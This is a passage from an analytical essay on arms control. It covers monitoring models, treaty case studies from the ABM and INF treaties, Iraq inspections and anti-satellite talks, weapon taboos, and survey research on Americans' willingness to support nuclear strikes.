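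Another study by Maurer, *The Purposes of Arms Control*, covers the American side of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defenses against incoming missiles. In 1969 the Pentagon wanted twelve defensive sites. The Senate split evenly over a first phase of only two, and the vice president broke the tie. Defense officials who had hoped for an American lead then began to favor strict limits, because otherwise the Soviets could build defenses that Congress would not pay for at home. The State Department wanted limits because it feared that such defenses would upset the nuclear balance. Both groups could accept a treaty that allowed each country two sites.

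This evidence is mainly about American motives, since historians have far fewer Soviet documents. States also do not always seek limits where a rival is ahead. *Arms Control Among Rivals* (Maurer 2021) advises the United States to refuse limits where it has a decisive lead and to seek equal limits where it can compete but not dominate. Where it does not want to compete, it can let the other side stay ahead, preferably in return for something else.

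Two states can both seek an advantage and still reach an agreement. One may deceive the other, or a weak leader may need a deal for political reasons at home. Each may also gain something different, as in 1922, when Japan accepted a limit of six tons of battleships for every ten American tons and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. Or the two may disagree about which of them a treaty will favor in the long run.

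Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, is more pessimistic. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, he argues that the United States wants to preserve the present world order while Russia and China want to replace it. In his view, their build-ups serve that goal, so they have no interest in the stability that Americans hope a treaty would protect. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least. The United States could easily agree on limits with Britain or France, but it does not need to. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), where Trachtenberg is vice president, likewise warns against the "mirror-imaging fallacy" of believing that an adversary shares American assumptions.

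But states with conflicting aims can still reach a bargain, as Coe and Vaynman's example of the two states showed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is also a difficult case for Trachtenberg. He thinks it served the Soviets, who afterward carried out their largest build-up of missiles able to destroy American forces, but *The Purposes of Arms Control* shows that Pentagon officials expected it to serve the United States. If each government thought the treaty would work in its favor, both could sign it without wanting the same kind of world.

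### Would everyone gain from restraint?

These arguments challenge an assumption behind Moloch, that all competitors would be better off if they all held back. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both arm. Suppose instead that one state is so far ahead in some technology that it gets 3 when both arm and only 2 when neither does. It would reject a ban even if inspectors could guarantee its rival's compliance. A world government could impose the ban, but the leading state would be worse off. The rival would have to offer that state something in return for its consent.

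A useless weapon does not create a trap either, because no state gains by breaking a ban on it. Moloch therefore explains only the cases in between, where a weapon is useful enough to tempt each state but leaves them all worse off once everyone has it.

To tell these cases apart, we can ask whether a government would still want the weapon if every rival gave it up for good. Early in the Cold War, the United States would probably still have wanted its nuclear weapons, because they made up for the Soviet advantage in conventional forces. Alexander's account fits the battleships of 1922 much better, since the naval powers signed the Washington treaty largely to avoid the cost of a race and had less reason to want more ships.

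### Is the argument circular?

The view explains nothing if we call a weapon useless simply because states agreed to ban it. To test the view fairly, we need evidence from before the ban of how useful the weapon was.

Incendiaries pass this test. Armies had used them against fortified troops long before 1980, so we can tell they were useful without knowing how the negotiations ended. Non-detectable fragments also pass, since no army had adopted them widely, but for the same reason banning them required little restraint.

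Blinding lasers are a harder case for this view. When states met in 1995, the US Army had at least ten laser weapons in development, and an observer might well have expected it to fight for them. Watts suggests that states may have decided that blinding lasers offered too little advantage, which comes close to inferring the weapons' value from the ban itself. But he also reports that the army seems to have designed these systems mainly to defeat optical sensors, which the protocol allows. This is a good defense of the view, because the evidence from before the ban suggests that armies valued lasers highly but had much less interest in blinding people.

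Whether the ban on gas supports this view depends on how useful gas was, and there is no agreed measure of usefulness. Watts considers gas a weapon of doubtful usefulness that states could therefore ban without losing much. Crootof thinks it proved useful in many situations and treats the ban as an exception to the rule.

A ban can also make a weapon less valuable. Crootof notes that states are less likely to pay for research on a weapon when they know they are not allowed to use it, so after a few decades it may look obsolete partly because of the ban. Even estimates of a weapon's military value made before a ban may come from people campaigning for one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, published a study questioning their military value in 1996, the year before the Ottawa Convention.

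Defenders of this view can reply that it describes a tendency. Watts grants that politics, culture or religion may matter more than anything about the weapon, and that patient campaigning can turn governments against a weapon they use widely. These concessions make his account more believable but harder to refute. With six criteria of unknown weight and only thirteen kinds of weapon, some combination of the criteria will fit almost any outcome.

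Predictions are a better test, because nobody can adjust them to fit the result. Watts predicted in 2015 that states would resist limits on new ways of delivering weapons, and Crootof predicted that they would not ban autonomous weapons. The recent withdrawals from the mine ban also support the view without circular reasoning, since the threat from Russia grew before its neighbors left the treaty. The strongest evidence against the view would be a weapon that commanders valued highly before a ban and then left unused in a war they were losing.

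## The view that the obstacle is checking compliance

Rivals sometimes fail to limit a weapon even when both can see the danger in building it. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments recognized that a race to build anti-satellite weapons could make war more likely, but they held three rounds of talks without reaching an agreement. Coe and Vaynman attribute failures like this to the difficulty of checking compliance. Since a state could prove its good faith by admitting inspectors, they set out to explain why states so often refuse.

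### A model of arming and monitoring

In their model, two states divide something of value, such as disputed territory, over many rounds. State A monitors and state B may arm. At the start of each round, A either acts against B or offers B a share. Acting against B, whether by invasion, air strikes, sanctions or a matching build-up, is costly and ends the game. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the share. If B accepts, it then decides whether to spend money on arming. If the attempt fails, B can try again in the next round. If it succeeds, A finds out at once, because B wants to use its new strength to demand more.

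A also has some chance of detecting an attempt before it succeeds. Without B's cooperation, A relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites. A may miss an attempt, but it never accuses B falsely.

Without a deal, B arms, and A either tolerates this or acts to stop it. Both outcomes waste resources. B also refuses monitoring because, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their appendix, A could use what it learned to do better in a conflict. B has no need to hide its intentions, since A already expects it to arm.

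A deal can spare both states this waste. B promises not to arm, and A gives B a larger share in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal collapses and both states act as they would have without one.

The deal must meet two requirements, which Coe and Vaynman call transparency and security. For transparency, A's chance of catching B cheating must be high enough to deter B. For security, monitoring must not reveal so much about B's forces that A would do better to turn on B than to keep the deal.

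### How often A must catch cheating

When A uses only its own intelligence, B gives nothing away and only the transparency requirement matters. A deal is then possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| δ | The weight each state puts on the next round compared with the present one |
| λ | The probability that one round of effort leaves B newly armed |
| τ | The probability that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded |
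| k | The cost to B of one round of effort |
| W | What B can expect from a conflict once it is newly armed |
| V | What B can expect if A catches it and the deal collapses |
| S | The surplus: what the two states together gain by keeping the deal |

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. B spends k for a probability λ of improving its position from V to W, a gain it discounts because it comes a round later. The left-hand side is what B risks losing. A can offer B at most the whole surplus, S, for keeping its promise. B loses that reward if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The combined probability is λ + τ(1 − λ).

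If, purely for illustration, δ = 0.9, λ = 0.1, k = 0.1, S = 0.5 and W − V = 4, the temptation to cheat is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 4, or 0.26. The expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 0.5, or 0.045 + 0.405τ. The loss is at least as large as the temptation when τ is at least 0.215/0.405, or about 0.53, so A needs a slightly better than even chance of detecting each attempt.

The detection probability A needs depends on the weapon. If a successful cheat gained only 3 instead of 4, a probability of 0.31 would be enough. Coe and Vaynman therefore think a limit of one hundred nuclear warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, since cheating would change the balance of power less. If the gain stayed at 4 but λ rose from 0.10 to 0.12, A would need to detect 70 percent of attempts. A country with an advanced nuclear industry has a high λ because it could build a bomb quickly.

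Civilian uses lower the τ that A can achieve, which makes the requirement harder to meet. A spy can report that a shipyard is building a battleship, but a hostile cyber weapon looks much like any other software.

### When inspections make a deal unsafe

Suppose in the example satellites and spies give A only a 30 percent chance of detecting each attempt. B would cheat, so A would not offer a deal. Inspectors could raise the chance to 60 percent, which would satisfy the transparency requirement. But they might also learn how well B guards its bases or how many other weapons it has.

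A numerical example shows how much harm this can do. The two states divide 1 in each round, which is worth 10 in total at δ = 0.9. Suppose that a conflict without inspections would give A 5.5 and B 4 and destroy the remaining 0.5, while a newly armed B would get 8. Let x be what A could expect from a conflict after inspecting B. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement then becomes 1 + 0.9x + 3.86 ≤ 10, where 1 is the value of the current round and 3.86 is what B could expect if it expelled the inspectors and started arming. So x can be at most about 5.71. If the inspectors' knowledge raised A's expected share from 5.5 to 5.72, a gain of just 4 percent, no division of the 10 would satisfy both states.

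Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. If it is mild, some level of inspection is thorough enough for A and safe enough for B, but if it is severe, no such level exists. The same holds when both states can arm and inspect each other, and a severe trade-off for either one prevents a deal.

They also prove that without the trade-off a deal is always possible, however much B would gain by cheating. With good enough monitoring, A would learn of an attempt immediately and could respond just as it would have without a deal. Both states would meanwhile save the cost of arming. The proof assumes that rounds are short, so that B cannot get far before A reacts, and that the two states can divide whatever they dispute in any proportion.

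This view differs from the view that states keep useful weapons because it assumes that any division is possible. If so, a state with a valuable lead can give up its weapons for a larger share of influence or territory, and usefulness alone never prevents a deal. Coe and Vaynman use this argument against scholars who stress the American desire for nuclear superiority. They reply that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to spend less to have it. But influence and territory are hard to hand over in exact amounts, and a government may reasonably trust its own missiles more than a rival's promise of better terms. Where compensation is impractical, military usefulness can block a deal that inspectors could easily have verified.

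### Iraq's palaces

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but American intelligence agencies could not provide it. Iraq had concealed most of its biological program for years, and outsiders learned of it only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had also come close to building a nuclear weapon before the war and still had the people who knew how. In the model's terms, the temptation was high and τ was low.

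Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured the American government, and these put Saddam in danger because the United States was helping his opponents in Iraq to overthrow him. The CIA infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed to search Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but he lived in them. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both concealing the weapons programs and protecting Saddam.

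In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved sites of this kind. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. But Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman draw heavily on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz. They conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if these had not endangered the regime, and that the 2003 war would then not have happened. Their explanation of the obstruction is persuasive because Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had little left to hide. Koblentz found no evidence for an older theory that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had the weapons.

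The claim about the war is less certain, since it depends on their view that the United States wanted Saddam gone largely because of his weapons. If the United States had other reasons, perfect inspections might not have satisfied it. They also argue, against scholars who doubt that inspectors could ever prove weapons were absent, that the Iraq Survey Group later searched the country thoroughly at modest cost. But that group worked after the invasion, when no Iraqi government was left to refuse it.

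In principle, a neutral inspector who reported only whether Iraq was complying would have avoided the problem. The United Nations inspectors were supposed to do this, but the CIA infiltrated them, which gave other governments a reason not to trust such an arrangement.

### Inspections the superpowers could accept

Coe and Vaynman study two other settings, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War. They calculate that the arms races in all three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending, adjusted for inflation, over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases are important, but it does not measure how much of that spending better inspections would have prevented.

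Officials in both periods did worry about the trade-off. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they might reveal that its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. In 1951 the CIA studied how the United States and the Soviet Union might inspect each other's forces. It concluded that thorough inspections would make it harder for the Soviets to hide weapons but would expose more American secrets.

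Negotiators got around the problem in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Satellites could count missiles in fixed silos, but the missiles in this treaty were on launchers that could move at night. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviets refused, and American officials then realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same freedom in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. People in Washington called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let the Soviets inspect a Kellogg's cereal factory. The CIA recommended no inspections at all.

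In a second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans asked for less. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were identical, but their second stages differed in size. American engineers designed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the missile's canister. Inspectors could then identify a banned missile without seeing the inside of a legal one.

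The Soviet leadership also came to think that inspections would do less harm than it had thought. At an August 1986 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, the head of the general staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganized the Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians outvoted him because they had concluded that inspections would embarrass the army without helping the Americans much.

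The scanner is good evidence for Coe and Vaynman's theory, since it limited what inspectors could learn and a treaty followed. The change in Soviet thinking fits the theory less well. The Soviet army had much the same weaknesses in 1986 as in 1983, but the government of a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, judged the danger differently. The severity of the trade-off therefore depends partly on who is in power.

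### Political upheaval as an opportunity

Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, treats politics of this kind as the main explanation. The book lists about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more common than wars between states. Vaynman argues that political upheaval in a country, such as a change of leader or public unrest, makes agreements with it more likely because its rivals become less sure of what it wants.

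The effect depends on what the rivals believed before. A government that is 90 percent sure an adversary would cheat sees no point in a deal. If the adversary's new leader lowers that estimate to 50 percent, a deal may be worth the risk, provided it includes intensive monitoring. A government that is 90 percent sure the other side will behave doesn't need a formal deal, since both can hold back without one. If its confidence drops to 50 percent, it will want a written agreement with light monitoring.

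In the stag hunt described earlier, the same drop in confidence would lead both states to arm. In Vaynman's argument, governments can instead use monitoring to make up for lost trust. The 1987 treaty is one of Vaynman's main cases. Three months before the signing, President Reagan's advisers were still arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been trying to work out what a scandal and a midterm election defeat meant for Reagan.

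This helps explain when states reach agreements, because domestic politics can change while the balance of power and the burdens of monitoring stay the same. But a rise in the number of agreements does not always mean that states have given up more weapons, because a treaty between two states that were already holding back informally only puts their restraint in writing.

### Distinguishability and integration

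Political change could open the way to a missile treaty partly because inspectors could check missiles without seeing everything else. Other technologies are harder to inspect this way. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain which technologies states can control. States have limited many dual-use technologies, so they replace the single label "dual-use" with two measures.

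Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on whether the two versions look different, come from the same production process, and are deployed differently, and on how quickly states can convert one into the other. For example, a laboratory and a weapons program may use the same microbe. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect cheating.

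Integration is how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and civilian economy. It tends to be high for cheap technologies with many uses. When it is high, inspectors checking one weapon may learn about many others. A visit to a drone factory could reveal weak points in other military drones and the trade secrets of a civilian industry, while a visit to a nuclear power plant reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

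Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Five changed enough over time to count twice, which made 29 episodes. The researchers left out components and general technologies, such as semiconductors and combustion engines, because states would have gained little from limiting them. Including them would have made the theory look better, since most would have scored as both hard to distinguish and highly integrated, and no treaty limits them.

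| Combination | Severe problem | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, low integration | Neither | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to distinguish, low integration | Detecting cheating | 6 | 3 |
| Easy to distinguish, high integration | Protecting secrets | 16 | 16 (in 3, victors imposed it) |
| Hard to distinguish, high integration (the "dead zone") | Both | 5 | 1, without verification |

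Early satellites and long-range rockets after 1970 are the two episodes with neither problem. Where the main difficulty was detecting cheating, states sometimes accepted intrusive inspections, as they did for nuclear and chemical technology. Where it was protecting secrets, they relied on their own intelligence or restricted the inspectors. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, limited when and where inspectors could go. Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, satellites since 1970 and modern biotechnology fall in the dead zone, where both problems occur. The Biological Weapons Convention is the only agreement in this group.

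Adding up the rows gives a clearer result than the authors' four categories. States reached agreements in all 18 episodes where the technology was easy to distinguish, but in only 4 of the 11 where it was hard to distinguish. High integration did not prevent agreement when the technology was easy to distinguish, although it affected the kind of monitoring states would accept. Integration may matter more when the technology is hard to distinguish. States reached agreements in 3 of the 6 such episodes with low integration and 1 of the 5 with high integration, but these numbers are too small to settle the point.

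An agreement is also weak evidence of restraint. Submarines count in the theory's favor because states made agreements about them, even though the rules on submarine warfare did not hold.

The scores are matters of judgment. *Dual Use Deception* rates fixed-wing aircraft as easy to distinguish throughout 1903 to 2020. Yet Coe and Vaynman attribute the failure to limit air forces between the wars to the difficulty of telling civilian from military aviation. Vaynman is an author of both studies. Chemical weapons and modern biological weapons have identical scores: hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet *Dual Use Deception* puts biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons outside it. The scores do not explain this difference, though it matches the treaties that followed, since only the chemical one has inspections.

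Some of the predictions are also hard to refute. Vaynman and Volpe expect "modest" prospects for technologies that are hard to distinguish but have few uses, so they can count both the failure of early rocket talks and the success of nuclear inspections as strong support. They rate 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support, one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against.

Vaynman and Volpe look for the effect of technology with everything else equal, and they do not claim that it decides the outcome. But in real negotiations, the balance of power and domestic politics were changing too. The best evidence comes from the cases they follow over time, in which the technology changed while the two rivals stayed the same.

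### Long-range rockets

In the early years of spaceflight, a rocket that could launch a satellite could also carry a warhead. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957 on a modified R-7, a long-range missile that had first flown its full range in a test that August. The United States launched its early Mercury capsules on modified Atlas missiles. Each country used the same sites to test missiles and space rockets.

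In 1964 the United States proposed that both sides freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defenses at existing levels. Space rockets would have remained legal, so the Americans wanted to make sure nobody stored them for use as missiles. Each country would have had to declare the factories that made its missiles and space rockets, announce its production plans and say what each space rocket was for. Inspectors would have examined every rocket before launch.

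The Soviets rejected the inspections, and the talks failed. American officials had private doubts about the inspections too, because inspectors might learn the characteristics of American warheads and of the devices that helped them get past defenses.

By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had diverged. Space rockets had become larger, and crews fueled them on open launch pads at well-known sites, often after waiting for good weather. The armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened silos in remote areas and later put some on mobile launchers, which had no role in the American or Soviet space programs. In 1962 American intelligence had reported that the Soviet space and missile programs shared rockets and launch sites, but by 1971 it could easily tell the two programs apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 the two countries limited their long-range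 missiles in the SALT I agreement.

Coe and Vaynman had attributed the same change to better spy satellites. SALT I limited silos and submarines, which satellites could see, but not the missiles inside them. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and that the 1971 assessment stressed differences between the rockets themselves. The two explanations probably depend on each other, because silos in remote areas make missiles easy to identify only if the other side can see them.

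The military balance had also changed. In 1964 the Soviet Union was behind and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have kept it behind. By the 1970s, the two arsenals were roughly equal. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that equality made a deal more attractive but argue that it could not have solved the problem of detecting cheating. They are right, but the Soviets would have had a good reason to refuse the freeze even if it had required no inspections. The case shows that a visible difference between civilian and military rockets made an agreement easier, but not that this difference was decisive.

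The two kinds of rocket may be converging again in other countries. China and Iran have both launched satellites from mobile launchers, and in 2022 Iran tested a satellite rocket that used solid fuel, as most military missiles do.

### Anti-satellite weapons

Satellites changed in the opposite direction. In the 1960s, they did a few specialized jobs, and American intelligence agencies expected to tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb with little difficulty. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit but has no verification provisions, because American officials thought their own intelligence was good enough.

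During the 1970s, both countries developed spacecraft that could maneuver and dock with others. A spacecraft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces came to depend on satellites for navigation, targeting and surveillance, and businesses began using them for shipping and surveying. According to *Dual Use Deception*, space technology had by then entered the dead zone. To rule out a hidden weapon, inspectors would have had to examine a satellite so closely that they could have learned a great deal about its owner's other forces.

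The first talks were in 1978 and 1979. President Carter's administration wanted a verifiable ban but recognized that verification would be extremely difficult. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle, which they feared could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. The Americans refused because they considered the shuttle civilian, but they could not find a good way to prove it was harmless. They also worried that the Soviets might hide weapons on satellites.

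A second attempt in 1981 and 1982 also failed. Secretary of State George Shultz turned down new Soviet proposals because they would be hard to verify. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that no one could verify a complete ban, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Inspections might help, but they would expose secrets about American forces and civilian space technology. In a third round between 1987 and 1989, American officials stressed the need for inspections but would not accept the risks of being inspected themselves.

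Bad relations between the superpowers cannot fully explain these failures. The two governments signed SALT II, another missile agreement, in June 1979, while the first anti-satellite talks were making little progress. They signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, with its elaborate inspections, the year the third round began. The same governments could agree about missiles but not about satellites, which is some of the best evidence for the theory.

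Their motives are harder to establish, because a government that does not want a ban can use verification as an excuse. Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted, because it expected the Soviets to refuse and so lose the moral high ground. The 1984 report came from an administration that had already rejected Soviet proposals, so its arguments may have been partly self-serving. The records from Carter's time are more convincing, since his officials were seeking a ban and still could not see how to verify one.

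Scharre and Lamberth found that both superpowers largely held back from anti-satellite weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, even though they had no treaty and neither could be sure what the other's spacecraft could do. The difficulty of checking compliance can explain why they had no treaty, but they must have had some other reason for their restraint.

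## The view that stigma and reciprocity hold states back

Even without a treaty, governments may refrain from using a weapon because they think doing so is wrong, because it would disgrace them, or because the enemy would respond in kind. If so, they could use one weapon but not another of equal military value, depending on how people view each weapon and who else has it.

### How gas became a weapon apart

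In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues that a taboo has helped restrain states from using poison gas. A taboo makes using a weapon unthinkable, rather than just disadvantageous. In his account, this one grew out of a series of historical accidents, and he denies that it arose because gas was uniquely cruel or useless. Shells and fire also maim people and burn them alive, and armies kept both.

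At The Hague in 1899, states banned shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The promise was easy to make because no army had such shells yet, but it put gas in a separate category before anyone had seen it used. When armies released gas in the First World War, critics could condemn it as a breach of a rule as well as a new horror. In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments declared that civilized opinion had already condemned gas, which made the norm look older and firmer than it was.

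Supporters of chemical weapons unintentionally strengthened the norm against them. After the war, American chemical companies wanted tariffs and the army's gas service wanted money, so both warned that an enemy's gas could devastate whole cities. Price argues that these warnings made people more afraid of gas and more eager to ban it.

The norm then became part of how governments saw themselves, since a state that used gas would no longer count as civilized. Governments felt less bound by it toward peoples they considered uncivilized, and Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s. Price thinks a taboo can exist despite such violations. He looks at how violators behave afterward, because a government that denies using gas or makes excuses for it has accepted that a rule exists. This is a fair test of whether a norm exists, but it shows little about why other states obey it, since a government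 that feels no guilt will also lie if it fears punishment.

### The nuclear taboo

Gas was stigmatized partly before armies used it, whereas the stigma on nuclear weapons came after their use. Nina Tannenwald, who developed the idea of a nuclear taboo in a 1999 article and a 2007 book, traces it to revulsion at the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As Goddard and Larkin (2025) explain in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, the taboo could restrain both leaders who came to believe that using the bomb was unthinkable and leaders who had no such scruples but expected the public to reject its use as immoral.

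Many officials in President Eisenhower's administration believed that atomic weapons could stop China's counteroffensive in the Korean War. Tannenwald argues that Eisenhower held back mainly because he worried about how people at home and abroad would respond.

Tannenwald also thinks a taboo on one weapon can make others more acceptable. Because people treated nuclear weapons as uniquely terrible, they came to regard everything else as "conventional", including napalm and the mass bombing of cities. Such a taboo may therefore do little to reduce the suffering in a war.

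### Military cultures

Jeffrey Legro offers a rival explanation in *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995). He compares three kinds of warfare that governments had tried to restrict before the Second World War: submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of cities, and gas. The rules on submarines were quite specific but collapsed early in the war, while the ban on gas held between Britain and Germany. If international norms had decided what states did, the clearest rules should have held best.

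Legro attributes the difference to the culture of each armed service, meaning its settled beliefs about how to fight. German submarine officers had prepared to attack trade, while the British navy built its plans around battleships and gave submarines a minor role, so Germany was quicker to abandon the submarine rules. The Royal Air Force believed in bombing the enemy's homeland, while the German air force had trained largely to support the army, so Britain was more willing to escalate in the air. Neither country's army had made gas central to its plans, and neither started using it.

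This challenges the view that military value decides which weapons states restrain, because the same weapon was worth more to one service than to another with similar technology. But culture is hard to separate from circumstances. Britain depended on imported food and fuel, so Germany had more to gain from sinking merchant ships than Britain did. After the fall of France, bombers were one of Britain's few means of attacking Germany.

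Legro and Price may both be right about gas. Officers who found it repugnant had less reason to train with it, and an army that had not trained with it was less likely to ask to use it in a crisis.

### Three reasons for restraint

Writers on taboos often don't distinguish among moral aversion, damage to a state's reputation and fear of retaliation in kind. All three can restrain the same government at once, but they imply different behavior.

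| Reason for restraint | If the enemy cannot reply in kind | If the attacker could stay hidden | If the enemy has already used the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral aversion | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Cost to reputation | Holds | Fails | Weakens, because others will excuse a reply |
| Fear of reprisal in kind | Fails, unless the enemy has a well-armed ally | Fails, unless the victim guesses who did it | Fails, unless the enemy could do worse |

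Scharre and Lamberth think that once fighting starts, armies hold back only because they fear the enemy's reprisal, not international condemnation. On this view, restraint in war is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Reprisal is easy to threaten because an army that already has the weapon can carry out the threat without a court or inspector.

If Tannenwald is right, Korea is a difficult case for the claim that reciprocity holds states back, because China had no nuclear weapons, although its Soviet ally did. A state may also worry that another country will follow its example in a later war. Goddard and Larkin note that some scholars call this "self-deterrence". A state can therefore fear reciprocity even when its present enemy cannot respond in kind. They also cite Reid Pauly's research on American war games during the Cold War, in which officials worried both about retaliation and about looking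 like warmongers.

Moral aversion can mean two things. One person may object to nuclear weapons as such, while another objects to them because they kill many civilians. If a small, accurate nuclear weapon could destroy a bunker and kill few civilians, only the first person would still refuse to use it.

Small, accurate nuclear weapons may either weaken or strengthen the fear of reprisal. A leader who expects less damage in return may be more willing to strike first. But a threat to retaliate with a small weapon is easier to believe than a threat to destroy a continent, so it may deter better. Goddard and Larkin add that people can use one norm to undermine another. Supporters of accurate nuclear weapons can argue that using them is more consistent with the laws of war than using older ones, and the norm against killing civilians would then help to weaken the nuclear taboo.

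### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Enemies who rely on reciprocity must know what they are reciprocating. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a place or time. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. These answers were best only because each person expected the other to think of them too. Schelling called such answers focal points.

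Armies at war can seldom negotiate, so each has to guess what limits the other will observe. A rule of "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. A rule that only a defending army may use gas might be just as humane, but the enemy is unlikely to guess it. "No gas" avoids these questions and gives both sides an obvious place to stop. An army that has slightly exceeded a limit on amounts has no clear reason to stop there rather than a little further on.

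Mistakes make the difference larger. Suppose that both sides follow the grim trigger strategy and cannot tell a false alarm from a real violation. If a "no gas" rule has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each month, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting ten months. If a limit on amounts raises the monthly chance to 20 percent, the limit has only an 11 percent chance of lasting as long, even if neither side cheats. These figures are invented, but an army can usually tell whether its troops have been gassed, and it can rarely measure how much gas the enemy has used along a whole front.

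The smallest nuclear weapons are not much more powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so a limit based on destruction alone would put the line somewhere else. Schelling thought the line between nuclear and conventional weapons was worth keeping because everyone recognized it, which made it a focal point. Focal points can explain why a limit settles in one place, but not why governments want a limit.

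### How firm is the nuclear taboo?

Researchers cannot watch leaders decide whether to start a nuclear war, so they have asked ordinary people what they would choose. In a survey experiment, they randomly assign people to groups and give each group a slightly different version of the same story. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, researchers can attribute the difference to the detail that changed.

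In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about a strike on al-Qaeda. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated President Truman's 1945 choice in an imaginary war that begins when Iran attacks an American warship. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used a version of the Iran story with different numbers of deaths in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*.

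| Experiment | Who answered | The choice | Support for the nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, Sagan and Valentino | A sample of Americans | A nuclear or a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda weapons site | About a fifth preferred it when both were equally likely to succeed, and about half when it was twice as likely to |
| Sagan and Valentino | A representative sample of Americans, July 2015 | A nuclear strike on an Iranian city, or a ground war that would kill 20,000 American troops | 60% approved, whether it would kill 100,000 civilians or 2 million |
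| Slovic and colleagues | 2,957 American adults, September and October 2024 | The same, with up to 40,000 American deaths in the ground war | Those who preferred a strike killing 100,000 rose from 14% with no American deaths mentioned to 50% with 40,000. For a strike killing 2 million, they rose from 15% to 36% |

Approving of a strike differs from preferring it, since some people will back a president's decision that they would not have made themselves. In the 2015 survey, a little over half of the respondents preferred the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. According to *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, from CISAC, a security research center at Stanford University, 67 percent preferred a conventional bombing that would kill the same number. The gap suggests that the aversion to nuclear weapons is real but small, with roughly one American in ten willing to accept that many deaths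 from conventional bombs but not from a nuclear one.

In Slovic's experiment, support for a nuclear strike rose steadily with the number of American troops at risk, whereas people who held a taboo in the strict sense would refuse regardless of the number. More than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike to save just 100 soldiers. When fewer than 8,000 American troops were at risk, support differed little whether the strike would kill 100,000 Iranians or 2 million. The researchers attribute this partly to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings stop growing stronger as the number of deaths rises.

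Support also depended on which options respondents saw. Among those who first saw only the strike that would kill 2 million people, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent once they could also choose one that would kill 100,000. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain". Among people who first saw the smaller strike, adding the larger one barely changed total support.

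Support also varied greatly among respondents. Those with punitive views on domestic questions, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as the least punitive. Women were more willing than men to strike whenever the story specified the number of American deaths, but less willing when it did not.

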